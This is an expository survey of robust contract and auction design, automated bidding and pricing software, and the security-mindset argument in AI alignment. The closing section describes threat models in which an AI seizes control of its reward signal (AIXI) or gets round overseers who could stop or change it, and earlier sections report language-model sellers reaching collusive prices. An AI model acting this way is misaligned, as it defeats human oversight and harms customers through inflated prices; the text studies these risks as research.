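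A designer can also use a prior to choose among the mechanisms that meet a worst-case guarantee. Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* describes this approach for a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. Infinitely many contracts share the highest guarantee, so the buyer can choose the one that does best under their prior. With a prior alone, the buyer would order very little from high-cost suppliers, to reduce what low-cost suppliers gain by pretending to have high costs. If the buyer is unsure only about the distribution of costs, the contract chosen this way keeps those orders but adds a minimum quantity. The buyer can also accept a somewhat lower guarantee to have more contracts to choose from.

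### Trusting a prediction

A seller may have a forecast from a machine-learning model without knowing how far to trust it. Researchers judge a mechanism that uses such a forecast by its consistency, which is the share of a benchmark it is guaranteed to earn if the forecast is right, and its robustness, which is the share it is guaranteed to earn however wrong the forecast is.

Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Price Predictions*, study goods in unlimited supply, such as software licences, with a prediction of the best single price to charge everyone. Their seller posts the predicted price with probability α and otherwise ignores it and runs an auction that needs no prior. This guarantees

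- a share α of the revenue from the best single price, if the prediction is right
- a share (1 − α)/λ of the revenue from the best single price at which at least two people buy, if it is wrong.

The number λ is 2 for two bidders and rises to about 2.42 for many bidders. With two bidders and α = 1/2, the guarantees are therefore 1/2 and 1/4. Prasad and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof auction can improve either guarantee without lowering the other. The second benchmark leaves out sales to a single buyer because no strategy-proof auction without a prior can guarantee a fixed share of one bidder's value when it is far above all the others.

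Suppose two customers value a licence at 100 and 60. The best single price is 60, which earns 120. The fallback auction sets each customer's price at the other's bid, so the first buys at 60 and the second declines to pay 100.

| Seller's policy | Revenue if the prediction is 60 (right) | Revenue if the prediction is 150 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Always post the predicted price | 120 | 0 |
| Post it half the time | 90 | 30 |
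| Ignore it | 60 | 60 |

The 30 is exactly a quarter of 120, so the second guarantee cannot be higher. A prediction of 101 would be as bad as one of 150, while a prediction of 59 would earn 118. Prasad and colleagues therefore also design a version that lowers the predicted price by a random amount, which protects the seller against small overestimates.

There are sometimes better ways to hedge against a wrong prediction than deciding at random whether to trust it. In *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023) consider the sale of a single item to bidders who come and go, with a prediction of the highest value. In their auction, the seller observes some early bidders, offers the item at the predicted price for a while, and then offers it at the highest value seen so far. If the prediction is wrong, this auction guarantees a larger share of the second-highest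 value than a coin toss between trusting the prediction and ignoring it would.

The theorems describe the available trade-offs, but the seller still has to choose α. If the only possible predictions in the licence example were 60 and 150, a seller who thought the prediction was more likely right than wrong would earn the most on average by trusting it completely, and one who thought it was more likely wrong would earn the most by ignoring it. Posting the price half the time makes sense for a seller who cannot estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, or who could not afford to earn nothing.

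## Incentive contracts when the agent's options are unknown

A seller who doesn't know what bidders believe still knows what they can do, because the auction's rules define the possible bids. Someone who hires a salesperson or a builder doesn't know everything the worker could do. The worker may know ways of earning the pay that the employer never thought of, and some may harm the employer.

In the standard model, a principal pays an agent to do work but sees only the output, so pay can depend only on output. If the principal knows all the agent's possible actions and how likely each output is under each action, linear programming can find the best contract. But Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, point out that this contract is often complex.

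The survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes a simple case in which the agent chooses between high and low effort, both sides care only about their average payoffs, and pay cannot be negative. The best contract pays only for the one level of output that is the strongest evidence of high effort, and nothing for any other level, even a higher one. Many real incentive contracts instead pay a fixed share of output, and others pay a bonus for reaching a target.

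### What a share of output guarantees

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, assumes that the principal knows much less:

- The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions. Each has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output.
- The agent may have any other actions as well, and the principal has no prior over them.
- Payments to the agent cannot be negative.
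- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected pay minus cost.

The principal judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could yield across all sets of actions that include the known ones. This assumes the worst about which actions are available to the agent, but still assumes that the agent chooses the one that is best for itself.

Suppose the contract pays the agent a share α of the output y. Let V be the agent's highest expected gain, after costs, from the known actions.

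1. Whatever else the agent can do, the action they choose must gain them at least V, because the known actions are still available.
2. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected pay, α·E[y], is also at least V.
3. The principal keeps (1 − α)·E[y], which is (1 − α)/α times the agent's pay.

The principal's expected profit is therefore at least V·(1 − α)/α.

For example, suppose the only known action always produces 100 and costs the agent 25. Then V = 100α − 25.

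| Share paid to the agent | Profit if the agent has only the known action | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

If the only known action has an expected output of 100 and costs the agent 25, the best share of output to give the agent is 1/2. In general, with one known action of cost c and expected output E[y], the best share is √(c/E[y]), and it guarantees the principal (√E[y] − √c)², which is 25 in this example. The principal cannot count on more than that, because the agent might also have a free action that produces slightly more than 50. The agent would prefer that action, since half of its output is slightly more than the 25 left from the known action after subtracting its cost from half of 100.

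A principal who was sure the agent had no other options would pay far less. A bonus of 26 for producing at least 100 is just enough to make the known action worthwhile for the agent.

| What the agent can do | Profit from paying half of output | Profit from the bonus of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the known action | 50 | 74 |
| Also a free gamble that produces 100 slightly more than 1 time in 26, and otherwise nothing | 50 | about 3 |
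| Also a free gamble that produces 100 slightly more than half the time, and otherwise nothing | 25 | 37 |

The bonus leaves the agent only 1 better off for doing the work, so even a poor gamble is tempting if it costs nothing. A half share of the output leaves the agent 25 better off, so they ignore the first gamble. If only the first two rows were possible, the bonus would still earn more on average as long as the chance that the gamble was available was below about 34%.

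This bonus does poorly because it is too small, not because it is a bonus rather than a share. A 26% share does exactly as well in the first two rows, and a bonus of 50 would guarantee 25, the same as the half share.

### Why a straight line

The shape of the contract matters once the known action has an uncertain result. Suppose it produces 50 or 150 with equal probability, still at a cost of 25. Paying the agent half of output still guarantees the principal 25, because both sides' expected payments depend only on average output. The best bonus contract pays about 87 for an output of 150 and nothing otherwise, and it guarantees the principal only 13.4. The agent expects to gain 18.5 from the known action, but would gain as much from a free gamble that produces 150 about 21% of the time and nothing otherwise. The principal would then keep 63 about 21% of the time, or 13.4 on average.

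Carroll's proof shows how to improve on any contract of this kind. It replaces the bonus with a fixed share of output that pays the same amount at the point where the bonus starts. Here the bonus starts with a payment of 87 for an output of 150, so the share is 58%. The share pays at least as much as the bonus at every level of output, so the agent's gain from the known action rises from 18.5 to 33. The principal's guarantee is 63/87 of that gain under both contracts, so it rises from 13.4 to 23.9. Cutting the share to 50% then raises the guarantee to 25.

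For other contracts, the line may start above zero. The principal can then remove the fixed part of the payment without changing the agent's choice. Therefore, no deterministic contract can guarantee more than the best share contract.

The rule against negative payments is essential. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the whole output for 75. The agent would just break even with the known action, and the principal would have 75 whatever happened next. Many workers couldn't pay 75 in advance or afford to lose it.

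### An agent with other motives

The guarantee holds only because the agent wants the pay. An agent who wanted the principal to lose could do nothing, which is an option the principal already knows about. Output and pay would then both be zero under the half share and under the bonus, so neither contract would guarantee any profit.

Carroll also covers cases between these two by allowing actions with a private benefit to the agent, such as an easier day or some of the materials to take home. If these benefits can be as large as b, the problem is the same as the original one with b added to the cost of the known action. In the example where the known action always produces 100, the formula gives these results.

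| Largest possible private benefit | Best share | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 11 | 60% | 16 |
| 24 | 70% | 9 |
| 39 | 80% | 4 |
| 75 or more | none | 0 |

The same table also applies to spite. An agent who would give up at most 24 in pay to see the project fail is no worse for the principal than one who can gain a private benefit of 24. Mild hostility therefore lowers the guarantee but leaves some of it in place, and the principal's best response is to pay more. The guarantee disappears when the spite or private benefit is worth at least 75, the whole surplus from the known action. For this reason, Carroll warns against using the model where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

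### When only part of the output is measured

Carroll's argument also requires the principal to pay for the output they care about. Suppose the known action still produces 100 at a cost of 25, but the principal can measure only 60 of it. The agent's pay sets a minimum only for the measured part. If the unmeasured part cannot be negative, the best contract pays about 65% of the measured part and guarantees the principal only 7.5. If the agent can also do unmeasured damage of 7.5 or more, perhaps by wearing out equipment to meet a target, the contract no longer guarantees the principal anything.

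That is still a worst case, in which the agent may have actions nobody has thought of. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that paying for the measured part of a job can do harm even when the principal knows all the agent's options. In one version of their model, an agent divides their attention between two tasks, and the principal can measure only the first. The agent's cost depends on their total attention, and they will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. The principal gets nothing if the agent completely neglects the second task.

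With a fixed wage, the agent doesn't mind how they divide their time and can follow the principal's wishes. But even a tiny payment for the first task makes the agent spend all their time on it. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the agent isn't risk-averse. A standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores but who should also encourage curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom use the model to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

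The effect is less extreme if the agent prefers a balance between the tasks. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 5 hours on tested material and 5 on everything else, and the value to pupils is the product of the two numbers. With a bonus for test results, the teacher spends extra hours on tested material, and each extra hour takes 0.8 hours from everything else.

| Strength of the bonus | Hours on tested material | Hours on the rest | Value to pupils |
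|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Weak | 5.5 | 4.6 | 25.3 |
| Moderate | 7 | 3.4 | 23.8 |
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A weak bonus helps slightly because the teacher does more work in total. A strong bonus doubles the time spent on tested material and destroys more than half the value. The teacher means the pupils no harm and has no secret options, so the case against strong incentives here does not depend on pessimistic assumptions. A proxy reward in AI training similarly rewards the measured part of the task.

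More measures would help, even rough ones. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) considers a principal who has a signal for each task but knows only the signal's average value for each choice of effort. Some linear contract, which adds up a payment for each signal, then gives the principal the highest worst-case payoff. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) also derives linear contracts from this kind of limited knowledge. These results deal with noisy measurement, but a task with no signal remains a problem.

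In the main example of Carroll's model, the optimal contract pays the agent half the output, while in Holmström and Milgrom's model it can include no incentive pay at all. The choice between them depends mostly on how much of the value of the agent's work the principal can measure. A share suits someone who runs a market stall, where takings minus costs are nearly all the owner cares about, but a salary is usually better for a teacher, because much of the value of teaching is hard to measure.

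### Objections to the worst case

A linear contract is still best if the principal knows the minimum cost of producing each average level of output. Carroll includes this extension to answer the objection that the worst case is absurd because it lets the agent produce valuable output at no cost. A linear contract is also best if the agent has at most one unknown action. It may not be if the unknown actions must closely resemble the known ones, as they might in a routine job.

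Another objection is that real employers don't maximize worst-case profit. Carroll's survey replies that employers rarely have a complete prior either, so both kinds of model are simplifications. The original paper suggests that people may settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models, and that paying the agent a share of output achieves this with very little information. This is a more believable account of how people write contracts than literal worst-case maximization.

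The worst-case explanation for linear contracts is still hard to test. Contracts that pay a share of output are common, as we would expect from the theory, but so are bonuses and fixed wages. Several models that use ordinary priors also produce linear contracts. According to the survey, research on robust mechanisms often justifies designs that people already use, and it still lacks a "killer app", a practical problem for which it provides a new and useful mechanism.

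Economists often assume that the principal knows all the agent's actions and then consider only linear contracts to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that the theorem doesn't justify this practice either. If the agent in the main example could only take the known action or do nothing, the best share would be 25%, just enough to cover the agent's cost, rather than 50%.

### Drawing the share at random

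Carroll's theorem covers only contracts without randomness. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that the principal can guarantee more by choosing between two shares at random and telling the agent the result before work starts.

Suppose the principal tosses a coin between paying 50% and paying 40%. The worst extra option is a free action that produces about 50 if the share is 50%, and about 37.5 if it is 40%. But if both actions are available, the agent always prefers the more productive one, since neither costs anything. So in the worst case, output is about 50 whichever share is chosen. The principal keeps 25 or 30, an average of 27.5, compared with 25 from always paying 50%.

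Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best way to randomize. Every contract the principal might draw is still a share of output, so Carroll's case for linear contracts survives. If U(α) is the agent's best expected gain from the known actions at share α, the highest possible guarantee is

max over α of U(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

In the main example, the principal can guarantee about 38 by drawing the share at random from a range between 0 and about 62%, which is about 50% more than the 25 from a fixed share. The improvement is proportionally much larger when the work is barely worth doing. If the known action cost 81 instead of 25, randomizing would raise the guarantee from 1 to about 4.7.

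This protection lowers the principal's payoff in the ordinary case, when the agent can only take the known action or do nothing. About 30% of the time, the random share is below 25% and doesn't cover the agent's cost. The random contract earns 38 on average, while a fixed half share earns 50. The principal has to be quite worried about unknown actions to prefer the random contract.

Randomizing can help even without payments. A head office might control a manager only by limiting the manager's choices, for example by capping spending. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who doesn't know the circumstances in which the agent will choose and may know only a bound on how far the agent's preferences differ from their own. Any action on a fixed list of permitted actions may be what the agent wants when it is far from what the principal wants, so the rule that does best in the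 worst case is random. *Random Cap* (2026) similarly finds that a random upper limit guarantees more than any fixed one, because for each fixed limit there are circumstances that suit it badly.

All this assumes that the draw doesn't affect the worst case. Kambhampati and colleagues consider that reasonable when the uncertainty is about a physical process or which agent turns up, since a draw held just beforehand changes neither. But the agent's options might depend on the draw, perhaps because the agent looks for new methods only after learning their share. In the main example, the principal could then count on no more than the original 25.

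## Bidding and pricing software: automated optimizers in markets

Companies that buy advertisements or sell goods online can change their bids and prices all day, unlike the agent in a contract model, who chooses an action once. Many companies let software make these changes. Such a program is a self-interested optimizer that searches for a cheaper advertisement or a more profitable price.

### The first search-advertising auctions

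In 1997 Overture, then called GoTo, began auctioning advertising slots on search pages. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword. The highest bidder got the top slot, the next highest got the slot below, and each paid their own bid for every click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses an example to show why this was unstable. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C. Since C won't bid more than $2, B can secure a slot with $2.01. A takes the top slot with $2.02, B answers with $2.03, and they go on outbidding each other by a cent.

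The climb stops when A bids $3.00. B would earn 200 × (4 − 3.01) = $198 an hour by paying $3.01 for the top slot, but 100 × (4 − 2.01) = $199 by paying $2.01 for the second. B therefore drops to $2.01, A drops to $2.02, and the climb begins again. One cycle takes about 100 bids. Two people who each change their bid once a day would complete it in seven weeks, and two programs that check every ten minutes would complete it in about eight hours.

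Unequal speed causes a different problem. If A has a fast program while B and C change their bids once a day, B gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because A's program will immediately top any higher bid. The search engine then earns at most about $2.02 per click, however much A and B value the clicks.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found these cycles in a year of bids for 1,000 of Overture's top keywords, from June 2002 to June 2003. Overture itself offered an autobidder. An advertiser entered the most they would pay, and the program raised their bid a cent at a time to get the best slot within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever it could keep the slot for less. When two advertisers used such programs, their bids formed a sawtooth of slow rises and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky saw this pattern for most keywords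 most of the time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky also estimated what Overture would have earned from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a strategy-proof design that charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value it placed on a click. VCG would have earned about 7% more on popular keywords, which had at least ten bidders on average, but 34% less on average across all keywords. Both estimates of VCG revenue are lower bounds, because advertisers may never have bid their full value. Edelman and Ostrovsky give more weight to the popular keywords, since markets were becoming more crowded. The bidding cycles clearly wasted effort, and about half the time they kept the top slot from the advertiser who valued it most, but the evidence that they cost Overture money is mixed.

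### A steadier auction

Google introduced the generalized second-price auction in 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Advertisers pay the next-highest bid, usually plus a cent, instead of their own. A therefore pays the same for the top slot whether it bids $5 or $10, so it has no reason to keep lowering its bid to just above B's. If all three advertisers in the example bid honestly, none can gain by changing its bid.

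| Auction | Top slot, per hour | Second slot, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, averaged over a cycle | about $500 | about $250 | about $750 |
| Generalized second-price, honest bids | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| VCG, honest bids | $600 | $200 | $800 |

Bidders can still manipulate the new auction. Suppose the second slot gets 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. If everyone bids honestly, A pays $4 a click for the top slot and makes 200 × $6 = $1,200. If A bids $3 instead, A gets the second slot for $2 a click and makes 199 × $8 = $1,592.

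This manipulation need not hurt the search engine. Edelman and colleagues looked for bids at which the auction could settle, where no advertiser gains by changing their bid or would want to swap places with the advertiser directly above. With any such bids, the search engine earns at least as much as it would from honest bids under VCG. In the original example, that minimum is $800.

Bids may not settle, though. In spring 2005 Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes on Google and Yahoo, which had bought Overture. On both sites, the median time an advertisement stayed on top was only 14 minutes. They couldn't see the bids, but they doubted that the value of a click changed so often. However, an analysis by Hal Varian, cited by Edelman and colleagues, found that the predicted settling points described Google's prices reasonably well.

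### When today's bids set tomorrow's price

In practice, a seller estimates the prior for Myerson's optimal auction from past bids, as Yahoo did. If the prior is fixed, a buyer does best by bidding honestly. But a buyer who expects to return may want to bid differently to change the prior used in later auctions.

*How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) gives an example with two buyers whose values for an item are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both bid honestly, each makes an average profit of 1/12. If the second buyer instead always bids almost nothing, the seller eventually concludes that the item is worth almost nothing to that buyer.

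Myerson's auction ranks buyers by a score, c(t), which is now about 0 for the second buyer and 2v − 1 for the first, where v is the first buyer's value. The first buyer's score is negative half the time, so the second buyer wins half the auctions at a price near zero. The item is worth 1/2 to the second buyer on average, so their average profit is about 1/4, three times what they would earn by bidding honestly.

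When both buyers manipulate the prior, one equilibrium is for each to bid as if their value were uniformly distributed between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller's average revenue then falls from 5/12 to 1/3, which is what a second-price auction with no reserve price earns. Manipulation therefore removes all the extra revenue from knowing the prior, which Tang and Zeng see as support for the Wilson doctrine.

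The model assumes patient buyers who can keep up a false pattern of bids, and a seller who maintains a separate prior for each buyer. If the seller instead pools bids from many buyers, each buyer has less influence over the price.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Sellers can also use software to set their prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and each uses a Q-learning program to choose among 15 prices. The program remembers both firms' prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each price it could charge next, it keeps an estimate of long-run profit, which makes 3,375 estimates in all. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

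new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The programs start with random prices and experiment less over time. They cannot communicate, have no prior information about how demand works, and are not instructed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues compared the resulting profits with competitive profit, which the firms earn when each charges the best price for a single period given the other's price, and with the profit of a monopolist who owned both firms. Depending on their settings, the programs earned the competitive profit plus 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. At a typical setting, learning took about 850,000 periods.

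When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other temporarily lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Economists call high prices collusive when such punishments sustain them. Making the programs less patient, by lowering their discount factor δ to 0.35, reduced their profit gain from over 80% to 16%, which is consistent with punishment sustaining the high prices.

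### Collusion or poor learning?

High prices can also occur because the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or optimized only current profit. Such programs cannot collude by threatening each other, because they either can't react to a price cut or ignore its effect on future profit.

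Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that this depends on how programs explore. In the experiments by Asker and his co-authors, the programs started with profit estimates that were far too high and tried a different price only after the current one earned less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues instead had programs explore at random in a market where cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Programs without memory then almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory that gave heavy weight to future profit still earned more than 80% of monopoly profit.

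*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a replication of the 2020 experiment, casts doubt on this explanation. It confirms that undercutting for one period is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible response to a program's fixed strategy raises profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from not playing the best response at only 0.2% in their main experiment. According to the replication, high prices are robust, but they last because the programs never try the deviations that would raise their profit.

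The programs had also adapted to the specific partners they trained with. When the replication paired programs from separate runs, with learning turned off, coordination fell by 80%. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a similar result from Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which collusion learned in training broke down in a different market.

High prices can last even when pricing programs have merely failed to find a profitable deviation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning programs can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes earlier work pointing out that customers pay those prices whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the programs are poor optimizers, more exploration could bring prices down, and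 the same paper cites experiments in which enough random exploration removed the effect. If threats sustain the prices, better optimizers could keep them high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the common view that programs reaching high prices without threats must be poor optimizers, which raises a third possibility, that programs may optimize well and still reach high prices without threats.

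### Language models as sellers

Few companies would wait 850,000 periods for a program to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

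Prices rose above the competitive level under both of the instructions that Fish and colleagues tested. The first included repeated reminders that the model should not undermine profitability, and profits under it came close to the monopoly level. The second included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices. When two sellers competed with different instructions, the seller with the second earned more, so an individual company might prefer the instruction that produces lower prices.

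Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices.

The problem persisted with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In a February 2026 repeat of the experiment with the first instruction, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, well below the 70% to 90% for Q-learning.

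GPT-4 could also keep prices low as a buyer. In repeated first-price auctions, two models bid for an item worth the same to both. Each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition there should push prices almost down to cost, and it did for most of the ordinary learning programs they tested. The main exception was UCB, a method that favours options it has tried less often. When two UCB programs competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

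Bichler and colleagues found that language models' pricing depended on their set-up. Models that received the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary of past results, and every 25 periods gave a set of prices with a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When models with different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues therefore warn regulators that checking a model and its instructions is not enough.

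Evidence from real markets is more limited. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is better at finding what customers will pay.

### Agents without regret

A designer who faces learning programs rarely has a reliable prior, but treating the programs as adversaries ignores that they are built to seek profit. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) take an intermediate approach in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*. They assume nothing about the sequence of events, only that the agent learns to respond reasonably well to it.

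The basic measure of how well an agent learns is external regret. If the agent takes action a_t when the circumstances are y_t, its average regret over T rounds is

max over a of (1/T) Σ [u(a, y_t) − u(a_t, y_t)],

where u is the agent's payoff. This compares the agent's record with the best single action it could have repeated throughout. An agent has no regret if this quantity falls to zero or below as T grows. Swap regret is stricter. It asks whether the agent would have done better by replacing one action with another every time it used the first.

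Bichler and colleagues report that in their all-or-nothing market, two programs with no swap regret must end up with average profits of at most one step on the price grid. Programs with no external regret can still sustain high prices.

Camara and colleagues illustrate their approach with a drug company that designs trials and a regulator who decides whether to approve each drug. The company wants every drug approved, while the regulator wants to approve only the good ones. Suppose one drug in three is good. The best trial for the company is one that every good drug and half the bad ones pass. A drug that passes is then exactly as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and two thirds of all drugs are approved.

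Whether that trial persuades the regulator depends heavily on the prior. If only 32% of drugs are good, rather than one in three, a recommended drug is more likely bad than good, and the regulator should reject them all. If the company recommends 45% of the bad drugs instead of 50%, the regulator will still approve the recommended drugs as long as at least 31% of all drugs are good. When one in three is good, this gets 63% of drugs approved.

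Camara and colleagues turn this kind of caution into a general method. Their designer forecasts the next case from past cases and chooses a policy that still works if the agent's response is only within ε of the best one. When the agent knows no more than the designer, the designer's average loss, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, is at most of the order of

ε + (agent's regret + forecasting error)/ε.

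This omits a small rounding error. If the agent's regret vanishes, the designer can make the whole loss vanish by reducing ε slowly enough, without knowing a prior. No such guarantee is generally possible against an unrestricted agent, because one early mistake by the designer could permanently change the agent's behaviour.

The assumption has to be stronger than ordinary no regret, because an agent with private information can meet that standard while using the information only when doing so suits its interests. Camara and colleagues therefore also judge the agent against the information that its behaviour under other policies would reveal. If the agent knows more than the designer, their guarantee includes an extra loss that may never disappear.

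Their policies depend on the outcomes of past cases, such as whether earlier drugs proved good, and not on the agent's past responses. The agent therefore cannot gain by misleading the designer the way Tang and Zeng's buyers did. But the designer must learn the truth after each round, which is harder in an advertising auction because the seller never sees what a click was worth.

Regulators can also use regret to test for collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a regret-based definition of non-collusion that identifies sellers whose programs either learn badly or learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. A regulator can therefore act without determining whether the high prices come from threats or mistakes.

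### Which flaws the programs found

Some market flaws became common once software searched for better bids and prices, although none of these programs was designed to disrupt a market. Overture's autobidders set off bidding cycles on most keywords because each step needed only a one-cent raise or an obvious saving. High prices are harder to reach by trial and error, since a seller has to give up the immediate gain from undercutting. Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach them, but language models did so within 300, apparently helped by what they had already learned about price wars.

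A buyer who manipulates a learned prior also gives up profit today for a better price later. Overture's autobidder could not make that tradeoff, because it only looked for the best slot at the lowest current price. A bidding program that maximizes profit over many months could profit from it, and a seller who updates reserve prices from recent bids would then be rewarding buyers for bidding low.

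## The security argument in AI alignment and its critics

Bidding and pricing programs exploited flaws in markets simply by searching for profit. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about what to expect from a much more capable optimizer. Some want to use the methods of computer security, where engineers assume that someone will find any flaw. Critics reply that nobody is attacking an AI system while its developers train it.

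### The security mindset

Schneier uses "security mindset" to mean the habit of asking how to make a system fail. One of his examples is a children's ant farm that comes with a card. The buyer writes an address on the card, and the company posts live ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send them to anyone a customer named.

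*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) applies the idea to AI. It is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it. It begins with a program that takes one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, random inputs would not hit one before the end of the universe, even at a billion a second, but someone who understands the program may find one. The dialogue attributes this difference more to the search for such an input than to the attacker's hostility.

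Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will read a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. The deeper skill is to stop relying on the file staying secret. The computer can store only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. It can still check the password a user types, but a thief who copies the file cannot log in with its contents.

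Hiding seven keys in seven places on a disk helps much less than it seems to. An intruder with an independent 10% chance of finding each key would find all seven only once in 10 million attempts, but an intruder who can read the whole disk gets them all at once. MIRI therefore recommends a short argument for why a system is safe, resting on as few assumptions as possible, with extra defences only as a fallback.

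For example, an AI system might improve its own abilities overnight while nobody is watching. Yudkowsky thinks developers should make the system pause after a set amount of improvement until a person approves more, so that safety doesn't depend on guessing how fast it could improve. This still requires developers to measure improvement correctly.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

*AI safety mindset*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, notes that a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that survives every attack opponents can think of. Anyone who expects a powerful optimizer to choose a particular option has a similar burden, because they are claiming that no other option scores higher.

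The article's main example is AIXI, a theoretical AI design by Marcus Hutter that maximizes a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the system. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be working as designed, since it is built only to maximize reward.

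The argument for treating AI alignment as a security problem has roughly these premises:

1. A capable AI system will search far more options than its designers can list or test.
2. The objective it pursues will differ in some places from what the designers want.
3. Search selects for high scores, so it will tend to find places where the objective overrates a bad option, even if they are rare.
4. A system with the wrong goals that understands its situation has a reason to get round its overseers, because they could stop or change it.
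5. Some failures of a very capable system will be irreversible, so designers cannot rely on finding flaws in use and repairing them.

The conclusion is that designers need an argument that covers every option the system could find, and that this argument should rest on few assumptions. Only the premise about overseers involves anything like an adversary, and even there the system defeats its overseers as a means to its own goal.

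### Why search magnifies small errors

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* supports the premise about search with two examples. In the first, a number drawn from the standard normal distribution exceeds 4 only about 0.003% of the time. (The essay's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.) But the largest of 100,000 draws exceeds 4 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always does. The same arithmetic explains why a wide enough search is likely to select an output with a flaw that only 1 in 10,000 outputs have.

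The second example concerns a small error in the target. A procedure draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from a target of 0.499, then does the same with a target of 0.501. A direct calculation gives the chance that the winner is above the target.

| Number of draws | Farthest from 0.499 | Farthest from 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
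| 10,000 | all but 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The change of target hardly matters with ten draws, but with 10,000 it moves the result from one end of the range to the other. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization can require mathematical precision even when the goal is only an approximately right answer.

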